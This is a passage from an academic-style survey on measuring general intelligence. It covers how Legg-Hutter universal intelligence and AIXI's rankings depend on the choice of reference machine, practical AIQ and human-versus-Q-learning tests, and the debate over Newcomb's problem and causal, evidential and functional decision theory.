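With 11 zeros, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than 0.001. An agent's total score is then half its score in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001 from the others. An agent that earns 0.9 in the chosen environment scores at least 0.45 overall, while one that earns 0.8 there scores less than 0.401, even if it is perfect everywhere else. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outscores the simple learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

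The same construction can make AIXI score lower than another agent. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behaviour over its first steps. At each of those steps, the environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 and some other agent a reward of 1. If that environment has half the weight and the early steps count for most of the reward, the other agent can outscore AIXI. This does not contradict AIXI's optimality, because AIXI was built for a different machine.

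Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a restriction on the machine, and proposed a minimum program length so that a few environments could not dominate the score. He also observed that, although the measure sums over infinitely many environments, a finite number of them determine all but an arbitrarily small part of the score on any machine.

### Adding an environment to the prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn these observations into general theorems. They use a slightly larger class of environments and discount later rewards, so that every score lies between 0 and 1. They define a universal prior as any set of weights that is positive for every environment, sums to at most 1, and can be approximated from below by a program.

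Their first lemma allows a designer to shrink all the weights in such a prior and give the freed weight to any one environment. For example, the designer could multiply every weight by 0.01 and add 0.99 to the weight of the chosen environment. Every environment still has some weight, so the result is still a universal prior. Since priors of this kind correspond to universal machines, reweighting the environments amounts to changing the reference machine.

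### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use the lemma to make AIXI follow almost any rule. Take any policy π that a computer can carry out, such as always choosing the same action. Let ξ be the mixture of all environments under an ordinary universal prior. Now define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

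$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture 0.005. While AIXI follows π, the two produce the same observations, so their relative weights never change. AIXI continues to assign a probability of about 0.99 to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from π. Its expected reward for departing is therefore at most about 0.0099, even if the original mixture predicts the maximum reward. If its expected reward for following π is more than 0.01, AIXI never departs.

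Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward for each correct prediction, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. AIXI can also play one low-paying slot machine for its whole lifetime without trying the others. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward avoids the problem in the prediction task, because later punishments don't affect its choices.

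A predictor does not face this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, and its errors are about actions it never takes.

### What the corollaries do to the scores

Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes AIXI's prior. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, because a table can store the worst actions for the first steps and discounting makes the later steps negligible. AIXI follows such a policy if its prior is dogmatic about it. AIXI defined with one universal Turing machine can therefore score close to the minimum on a measure defined with a different one.

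Corollary 14 leaves AIXI alone and changes the measure. Suppose there are two possible actions, left and right, and AIXI's first action is left. The designer adds an environment in which going left first brings a reward of 0 forever and going right first brings 1 forever. At ε = 0.01 this environment has a weight of 0.99, and the original prior keeps 0.01. AIXI's score is then

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times V \le 0.01$$

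where V is its original score, which cannot exceed 1. Any policy that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. The table gives three agents with invented original scores.

| Agent | First action | Original score | Score in the new environment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Left | 0.80 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Random agent | Left or right, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| Poor agent | Right | 0.10 | 1 | 0.991 |

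The order has reversed. Every agent that makes no random choices now scores either at most 0.01 or at least 0.99, and its first action alone determines which. Its later behaviour can change the score by no more than 0.01.

Conversely, Corollary 15 shows that for any computable policy, some universal prior puts the policy's score within ε of the highest possible. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy the policy, and AIXI scores highest on the measure that uses its own prior, so the policy's score must be close to AIXI's. Leike and Hutter point out that "do nothing" can be nearly the most intelligent policy by this measure.

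Leike and Hutter also prove that all agents can tie when only the first $m$ steps count. They build a machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits that determine, at each step, whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so on average an action doesn't affect what happens next. Every policy gets the same score, even though this "indifference prior" gives every environment some weight. Replacing equal weights with a universal prior therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will score differently.

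### No policy dominates another

None of these manipulations could change the ranking of two agents if one dominated the other. Hutter proved in 2002 that no policy dominates AIXI, a property called Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has this property (Theorem 18), so it gives no reason to rank AIXI above any other policy.

Suppose another policy dominated a policy π. The other policy does better in some environment, so the two must choose different actions after some history that both could reach. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which replays the observations and rewards of that history. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. π does better than the other policy in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment's program only has to store the history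 and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not.

In the first example, agent C came last under any weights. C can come first if we add an environment that gives 1 for C's first action and 0 for the first actions of A and B. If the new environment has 40% of the weight and the two original environments share the rest equally, C scores 0.58, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.33.

The same argument works for any two deterministic agents that act differently while rewards still count. Each has a buddy environment, and the mixing lemma lets the designer give that environment enough weight to decide the ranking. The first agent therefore ranks higher under one universal prior and the second under another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

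### Restricting the choice of machine

One could object that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. Their theorems also show only that bad machines exist, not how often two machines that people might actually choose would rank two real agents differently. Legg and Hutter could therefore still be right to expect only minor effects from sensible choices. But excluding unnatural machines requires a definition of "natural" that doesn't depend on whether a machine gives the expected ranking.

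One possible restriction is to start with an ordinary machine U and allow only machines with short translations to and from it. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of the translations for two of their constructions.

| Prior used by the rigged machine | Bits to run the rigged machine on U | Bits to run U on the rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
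| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The rule easily excludes the indifference prior. If 10,000 steps count, the second translation must be at least 10,000 bits long, because the rigged machine has no shorter programs. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. At ε = 0.01, running U on the rigged machine takes only 7 extra bits. The other translation is long if π is complicated, but a simple policy such as "always choose the first action" adds very little. Keeping AIXI following π even after long runs of bad luck requires a smaller ε, but each additional bit halves ε.

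The environment in Corollary 14 seems to need an equally short program. It has to specify only one action and two constant rewards, and reducing all the other weights to 1% adds about 7 bits. A limit on translations would therefore have to be very tight to prevent that reversal. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the rule measures every machine against U, which someone still has to choose.

### The search for a natural machine

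Müller tried to do without a starting machine. In his example, a strange computer can imitate an ordinary one using one bit, while the ordinary one needs a million bits to imitate the strange one. He proposed that unnatural computers are in general those that are hard for other computers to imitate.

He made this precise by feeding random bits to a universal computer. After reading a bit, the computer behaves like some other computer, so a stream of bits produces a random walk through the set of all universal computers. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, regardless of where it started, those shares would be natural weights. An average over all computers, weighted by these shares, would then replace the single reference machine.

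Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never come back. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set, and relabelling the outputs of all its computers gives another set that is equally justified.

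He expects every similar attempt to fail for the same reason. For instance, one can describe the state of a gas as a string of bits by listing either the positions of the particles first or their velocities first. The two descriptions can differ in complexity, and nothing in the theory of computation favours either. He argues for this broader conclusion but does not prove it, though Leike and Hutter knew of no successful alternative in 2015.

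In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) considers a different average, which gives some weight to every universal machine. He proves that the resulting prior is the same as the prior of some single universal machine, so choosing the weights still amounts to choosing a machine. Young also shows that data can correct these weights, so that a predictor's average excess error falls to zero as its dataset grows. This again helps with prediction, but it does not determine how to weight environments in a test.

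*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes a more openly goal-directed approach by Sunehag and Hutter. They started from one machine and looked for better ones, on which useful programs are short. This may produce good machines, but someone must first judge which programs are useful.

### Judging agents in the long run

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. Because early rewards count most, AIXI has to act before it knows much, and its prior then determines what it ever learns. An agent that explores more could overcome a bad prior, and researchers could judge it by its eventual performance, without weighting environments.

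*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defined two standards of this kind. The strong standard requires an agent's expected future reward to approach the best achievable in every computable environment, while the weak one requires this only on average over time. The paper proved that no agent can meet the strong standard under reasonable discounting, and that no computable agent can meet either. BayesExp, an agent with extra bursts of exploration, meets the weak standard whichever machine is used to define its prior.

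The negative result about the strong standard applies only to agents that make no random choices. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented an agent called Inq that meets the standard with probability 1, provided it does not become ever more farsighted. Inq explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Random exploration can become rarer without ever stopping, as when an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that their result holds for any prior that gives every environment some weight, so the choice of machine no longer decides whether the agent eventually succeeds.

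A drawback of this independence is that the standard compares an agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Assuming that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal rewards forever, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that agents meeting the strong standard must keep trying everything. Any event therefore either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning unable to do anything that could destroy it.

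The long-run standard also does little to help rank agents. It is pass-or-fail, and no computable agent passes, so every agent that anyone could build gets the same result. The standard sets no deadline, so no finite test could show whether an agent was on course to meet it.

### The measure in 2026

Researchers now use the measure mainly as a theoretical reference point. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses it to treat intelligence as a continuous scale. The report places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of a median human and superintelligence (ASI) above large groups of human experts, with AIXI as the endpoint. It does not calculate a score for any system and describes its use of the measure as "not literal".

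They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together. To compare it with a model that has already been trained, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system could do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI would be certain to do better only as the set grew towards all computable tasks.

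*From Grind to Grasp* departs from Legg and Hutter's measure because that measure ignores how much computation an agent uses. The paper's alternative counts the work needed to reach a goal, but it still measures the length of descriptions on a fixed reference machine.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in our world. One could restrict the tasks to those of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A milder option is to choose a different reference machine. They note that theorists often consider this choice irrelevant, but concede that in practice it "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance". They suggest training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, though someone must still decide which sources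 are interesting.

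## Attempts to run the universal measure as a test

No computer can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure exactly, but a test can estimate it from a sample of environments. Two teams reported such tests in 2011. One ranked learning programs on thousands of randomly generated environments, and the other gave the same generated tasks to people and a simple program. These experiments give some idea of what happens when designers choose a reference machine in good faith, whereas the proofs show the effects a badly chosen one can have.

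### Environments as random programs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The tester draws random bits until they form a complete program, runs the program as an environment, and records the agent's reward. After N programs, the agent's estimated score is the plain average

$$\text{AIQ} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}$$

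in which $R_1$ is the agent's reward in its one trial with the first program, and so on. The formula has no weights because the sampling supplies them: each extra bit makes a program half as likely to come up. Testers therefore never have to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. They also never learn how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it.

The method still needs a reference machine. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine with built-in physics might match the real world better but would be much harder to develop. They chose BF, a language with only eight symbols, because it is simple and easy to sample from. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could include chance.

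Some programs never stop, and no procedure can always identify them in advance, so the test discards any program that exceeds 1,000 steps in one cycle of interaction. Trials have a fixed length, and all rewards in a trial count equally. Discounting would give the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has learned the most.

Rewards run from −100 to +100, and the first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses their sign. If a random agent averages +60 in some environment, it averages −60 in the reversed copy, because it ignores rewards and behaves the same way in both. Its expected AIQ is therefore zero. A learning agent can do better by adapting to each copy. For example, if a program returns the agent's action as the reward, the agent can learn to choose the highest action in one copy and the lowest in the other. If a program gives the same reward whatever the agent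 does, every agent averages zero across the two copies.

### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions.
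- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

With five symbols and trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in this order, from lowest to highest, as Legg and Veness had expected. Random scored zero. In shorter trials the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model took longer to learn. The others kept their order.

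The researchers then varied the machine. They used 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of five, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computation. None of this changed the results qualitatively, although agents learned more slowly with more symbols. Legg and Veness called BF a single data point, but took some hope from its being the first and only machine they had tried. Their variations were all small changes to one language, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would rank on a machine resembling Lisp.

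### Replications

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. Under the default settings, the agents ranked in the same order by best score as in the original experiments. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents stayed within 1.4 points of the originals at every trial length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before at 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, perhaps because Vadinský did not know its original settings.

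Contrary to the original report, changing the number of actions altered the agents' ranking. As the number grew, every agent except Freq scored lower, and MC-AIXI's score fell most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol machine. If so, the tuning partly explains the change in ranking, and retuning the agents for each machine might reverse it. When he enlarged the observations instead, only MC-AIXI changed rank.

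An agent's own settings could greatly affect its score. Vadinský ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings at 100,000 cycles, and the average score was 47.5. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned further averaged 49.5. The worst group of settings averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. The agents' overall results differed by less than this, so a ranking by best score depends partly on how thoroughly the tester searches for each agent's best settings. In the published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to changes in its settings.

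Trial length mattered again when Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, added two agents that use neural networks. Both reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning with enough training, but they started from lower scores, and results differed widely when training was short. A test with only short trials would therefore show a large gap between architectures that almost disappears in long ones.

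### People and Q-learning on the same tasks

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) examines whether one test can put people and programs on the same scale. It uses a simplified version of a test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed for any kind of agent in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010).

Each task takes place in a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move through it by repeating the same fixed sequence of actions from different starting cells. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. The player moves at the same time and collects any reward in its cell, so it does well by predicting where Good will go next. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a player moving at random averages zero.

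The participants were 20 students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each received seven tasks totalling 350 moves, with networks of three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves per task. Q-learning played the same 20 sets of tasks, which gave 140 results for the humans and 140 for Q-learning.

People saw the cells as coloured squares, with thick borders around those they could enter. Abstract symbols stood for the characters, and the designers avoided any with an obvious meaning, such as a skull for Evil. Arrows in green or red circles marked gains and losses. Q-learning received a description of the cells' contents. At the start, neither the people nor Q-learning had any information about which character was Good.

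Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). The published statistics imply a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead, so a modest human advantage remains possible. Before the comparison, the researchers had also tried 400 combinations of Q-learning's two main settings, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and picked a favourable one.

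Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence that their test was not general enough, since a test may work for people or for machines separately and still fail to place both on one scale. They did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person.

### Simple tasks or unfamiliar ones

The researchers mainly blamed the choice of environments, because they thought universal weighting favours simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) added that the networks were small enough for Q-learning to store the possible situations in its table. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and there was no noise.

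The claim that the tasks were "too simple" means that their short repeating cycles gave a more intelligent player little to exploit. It does not mean that both sides had mastered them, since their averages were far below the maximum reward of 1 and some participants found the most complex patterns very difficult. The analysis found no significant change in how far people trailed as the networks grew from three to nine cells. But every network used the same kind of cycle, so this result is weak evidence about richer tasks.

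The other explanation is that the test removed what people are good at. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. The designers had rejected an ordinary two-dimensional grid because people and many animals have built-in abilities for navigating one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also acknowledge that each task was independent of the others, so people could not build on what they had learned. Q-learning kept its advantage, because it got its information in exactly the form its table requires.

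Insa-Cabrera and colleagues denied that the environments were biased against people and thought the opposite was arguable. The experiment cannot settle the matter because it varied neither the familiarity of the tasks nor the kind of pattern. One could test the first explanation by adding characters that react to the player while keeping the abstract display, and the second by presenting the same cycles as a familiar game. Both explanations could be partly right.

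### The weight on trivial environments

The complaint about simple patterns applies to universal weighting as a whole. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note that with weights of $2^{-K}$, an environment with a complexity of one bit would come up in half of all draws. If testers excluded repeats, they would more or less work through the environments from the simplest upwards. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) argues that this weighting can reward the wrong agents, because a very simple program can outdo the smartest person at many simple tasks.

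The objection applies only partly to the comparison with people. The designers used one network of each size from three to nine cells, so large networks were as common as small ones. But the sequences that Good and Evil followed favoured short patterns. In the three-cell network, the sampling rule gives a sequence of one action a third of the time, and if that action is to stay put, Good never moves.

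In the AIQ test, almost 40% of the sampled programs had ten symbols or fewer. The share was not higher because there are many more long programs than short ones. Legg and Veness agreed that programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, but they found many with about 30 symbols incomprehensible.

Hernández-Orallo (2014) shows in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* that this balance depends on how the machine encodes programs. Suppose each character takes four bits, which allows 16 characters, and one of them marks the end of the program. Each additional character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so their total weight falls by only 1/16. With 12-bit characters it falls by 1/4,096, so the total weights look almost uniform over a long range of program lengths.

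Hibbard proposed a minimum task complexity as one remedy, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider any such minimum arbitrary. Another remedy is Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's adaptive test, which adjusts task complexity to the agent.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues preferred environments that contain other agents, which random programs almost never produce. Agents that passed one level would become companions or competitors for the agents tested at the next. The researchers did not want simply to copy the environments of human life, because the test would then depend on humans and be useless for measuring intelligence far above the human level.

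### Sampling by difficulty

An older test avoids the problem by fixing the number of tasks at each level of difficulty. The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, asks for the next letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and the answer is m. Difficulty here is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The score is

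$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^{e} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

where Hit is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. There are N sequences $x_{i,h}$ at each difficulty $h$, and the exponent $e$ sets how much the harder levels count. If $e = 0$, all levels count equally.

In the C-test, the program that generates a sequence is also the solution. Hernández-Orallo argues that in interactive tasks the program that generates the environment and the solution can differ, and that difficulty should depend on the simplest policy that performs acceptably. An environment with intricate rules is easy if "always go left" works well enough. Testers would first decide how much weight to give each level of difficulty and then sample environments within each level.

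The choice of weights can still determine the ranking. Suppose agent D scores 0.9 on difficulties 1 to 10 and 0.1 on difficulties 11 to 20, while agent E scores 0.6 and 0.5.

| Weight of difficulty h | D | E | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at each level | 0.90 | 0.60 | D |
| Equal at every level | 0.50 | 0.55 | E |
| Proportional to h | 0.31 | 0.53 | E |

Hernández-Orallo favours giving harder tasks at least as much weight as easy ones. With equal weights, an agent that succeeds up to difficulty 20 scores twice as high as one that succeeds only up to 10. But he accepts that the purpose of the evaluation determines whether failing easy tasks matters more than excelling at hard ones.

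Sampling by difficulty also limits the influence of the reference machine. If changing the machine adds ten bits to a task's complexity, the task might move from difficulty 50 to 60, whereas its universal weight would fall by a factor of 1,024. This helps less with very simple tasks, where ten bits can change the difficulty completely.

The main practical obstacle is measuring difficulty. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs. For interactive tasks, designers must also decide what score is acceptable. If "always go left" earns 0.7 and only a long program earns 0.9, the task is easy if the pass mark is 0.6 but hard if it is 0.8.

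## Newcomb's problem as a test of decision procedures

The learning agents in the AIQ experiments differed mainly in how quickly and how well they learned about an environment. Agents can also differ only in their decision procedures. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. Philosophers have used it to compare decision procedures by how much money agents make by following them, and still disagree about whether that comparison is fair.

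### The boxes and the averages

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast this choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this, but not what she predicted.

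| Choice | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two principles conflict in Nozick's example. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever box B contains, so it dominates. But the predictor is usually right, so one-boxers usually find box B full and two-boxers usually find it empty.

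If she is right with probability $p$ about both kinds of agent, their average winnings are:

- One-boxers: $1{,}000{,}000p$
- Two-boxers: $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000(1 - p)$

One-boxers do better if $2{,}000{,}000p > 1{,}001{,}000$, which means that $p$ must exceed 50.05%.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
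| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

### How CDT, EDT and FDT choose

Three decision procedures dominate the debate: causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT). All three choose the act with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j) \, U(o_j)$$

where $U(o_j)$ is the value of outcome $o_j$, and $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)$ is its probability in an imagined situation where the agent does $a$. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain that the theories differ in how the agent should construct that imagined situation. The examples here use a predictor who is right 99% of the time and agents who care only about money.

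An agent that follows EDT judges an act by what it indicates. Taking only box B would be strong evidence that the box is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes would be equally strong evidence that box B is empty, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

Under CDT, an agent judges an act by what it causes, imagining that the act and its effects change while everything else stays the same. The predictor has already left, so the probability $q$ that box B is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever $q$ is.

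An agent using FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow if that function gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both give the same answer to the same sum. If the agent's function gave the answer "take both boxes", an accurate model of it would too, and box B would probably be empty. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

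EDT and FDT lead to different choices in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent that follows EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, while agents that follow CDT or FDT smoke. Under FDT, the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision because it does not contain a model of anyone's reasoning.

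FDT differs from both CDT and EDT when box B is also transparent and the predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to take box B alone on seeing both boxes full. Once the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B, its choice gives no further evidence about what the box contains. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, while FDT still recommends taking only box B.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
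|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |

FDT is also the least developed of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what else would be different if a function gave an output other than its actual one. Their equations assume the agent already has a correct diagram of these dependencies. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Anything follows from a falsehood by the usual rules of proof, including both that box B is full and that it is empty.

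### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often argue that their wealth is evidence of their rationality. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had given this reply in 1978, and James Joyce endorsed it in 1999.

The reply is that the agents had different options. When the predictor is right, a one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum, while a two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the larger. On this view, the gap in wealth comes from what the predictor offered them and doesn't measure how well they chose.

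Wells supports this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills box B if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others take both, one-boxers will be far richer, though any of them could have had $1,000 more by taking both. Wells argues that Newcomb's predictor may be doing much the same if she relies on a brain scan. The analogy is open to question because eye colour has nothing to do with how people decide, whereas a scan can predict choices only by detecting something connected with those choices.

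Lewis asked whether a predictor could leave followers of EDT poorer instead by announcing a reward for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, and showed that she could not. Once the agent believes the announcement, making the rewarded choice would be good news, so EDT recommends it. Followers of CDT, unlike followers of EDT, can therefore know in advance that the choice they consider rational will leave them poorer. Lewis called the dispute a standoff and did not expect to convert anyone. *Richness and rationality* also argues that comparing wealth does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

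### A test with equal opportunities

Wells tries to break the standoff with a problem in which a fair coin, rather than the predictor, determines what the agent can win. The coin puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent can take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, or buy it for $3,000, which loses $2,000 on average. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box and sets a light:

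| Contents | Predictor expects the agent to take it for free | Predictor expects the agent to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Light on | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill | On or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for nothing or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose a follower of EDT trusts the predictor completely, looks, and sees that the light is on. Buying would indicate that the predictor expected it, and with the light on, the box must then contain the cheque, so buying is worth $3,000. Taking the box for free would indicate the opposite prediction, which leaves a 1/3 chance of the bill, so it is worth only about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. EDT recommends buying in both cases.

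Before looking, however, the same agent prefers to take the box for free. A follower of EDT knows what it would choose after seeing the light, so it pays $2,000 to avoid seeing it. It then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average overall. A follower of CDT reasons that paying cannot change what is in the box, so it looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

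Wells concludes that this difference in wealth does reflect the quality of the decisions, because everyone faces the same coin. One objection is that followers of EDT lose only because they cannot commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that followers of CDT cannot commit in advance either and still do better.

Arif Ahmed defends EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. Ahmed says that Wells's example can generate four different problems and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them, though they typically have better opportunities. He also presents a case in which the two groups have equal opportunities and followers of CDT end up poorer. So agreeing to compare agents with equal opportunities would not settle the dispute,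 because each side has a problem that it believes meets this condition and favours its own theory.

### Experiments on acts and experiments on theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends judging decision theories by their results. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who learns what a drug does by varying one thing and controlling for the rest. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment.

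In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she assigns acts after the predictor has filled the boxes, two-boxers earn $1,000 more than they would have by one-boxing. If she assigns decision theories before the prediction, agents with a theory that recommends one-boxing earn more. Greene thinks defenders of one-boxing and defenders of two-boxing disagree about which experiment matters, and that casting this as a dispute about expected utility is a distraction.

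The smoking lesion problem shows why the experimenter has to assign the theories rather than compare people who already hold them. Smokers in that world die more often because more of them have the lesion. But making people smoke, or giving them a theory that recommends smoking, does not give anyone a lesion, so both of Greene's experiments favour smoking.

Greene's main reason for testing theories is that rationality should not be a handicap. If agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he suggests, those who tend to do best are the most rational. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people win a prize if they separately name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and choosing at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling considers a rule that works this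 well rational, however one justifies it.

Greene excludes experiments whose rewards refer directly to the agent's theory. We learn no more about CDT from a demon who kills its followers than we learn about a flu drug from a poisoner who targets patients taking it. Newcomb's problem is allowed because the predictor responds to the choice she expects. Greene also excludes cases where the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. Adopting a theory could not then affect the prediction, so the experiment would test whatever produced the agent. Even with these restrictions, Greene suspects that no theory does best in every remaining case.

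### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call a problem fair if the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, and not on which procedure led it there. They also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason. A problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to agents she predicts will follow EDT is unfair.

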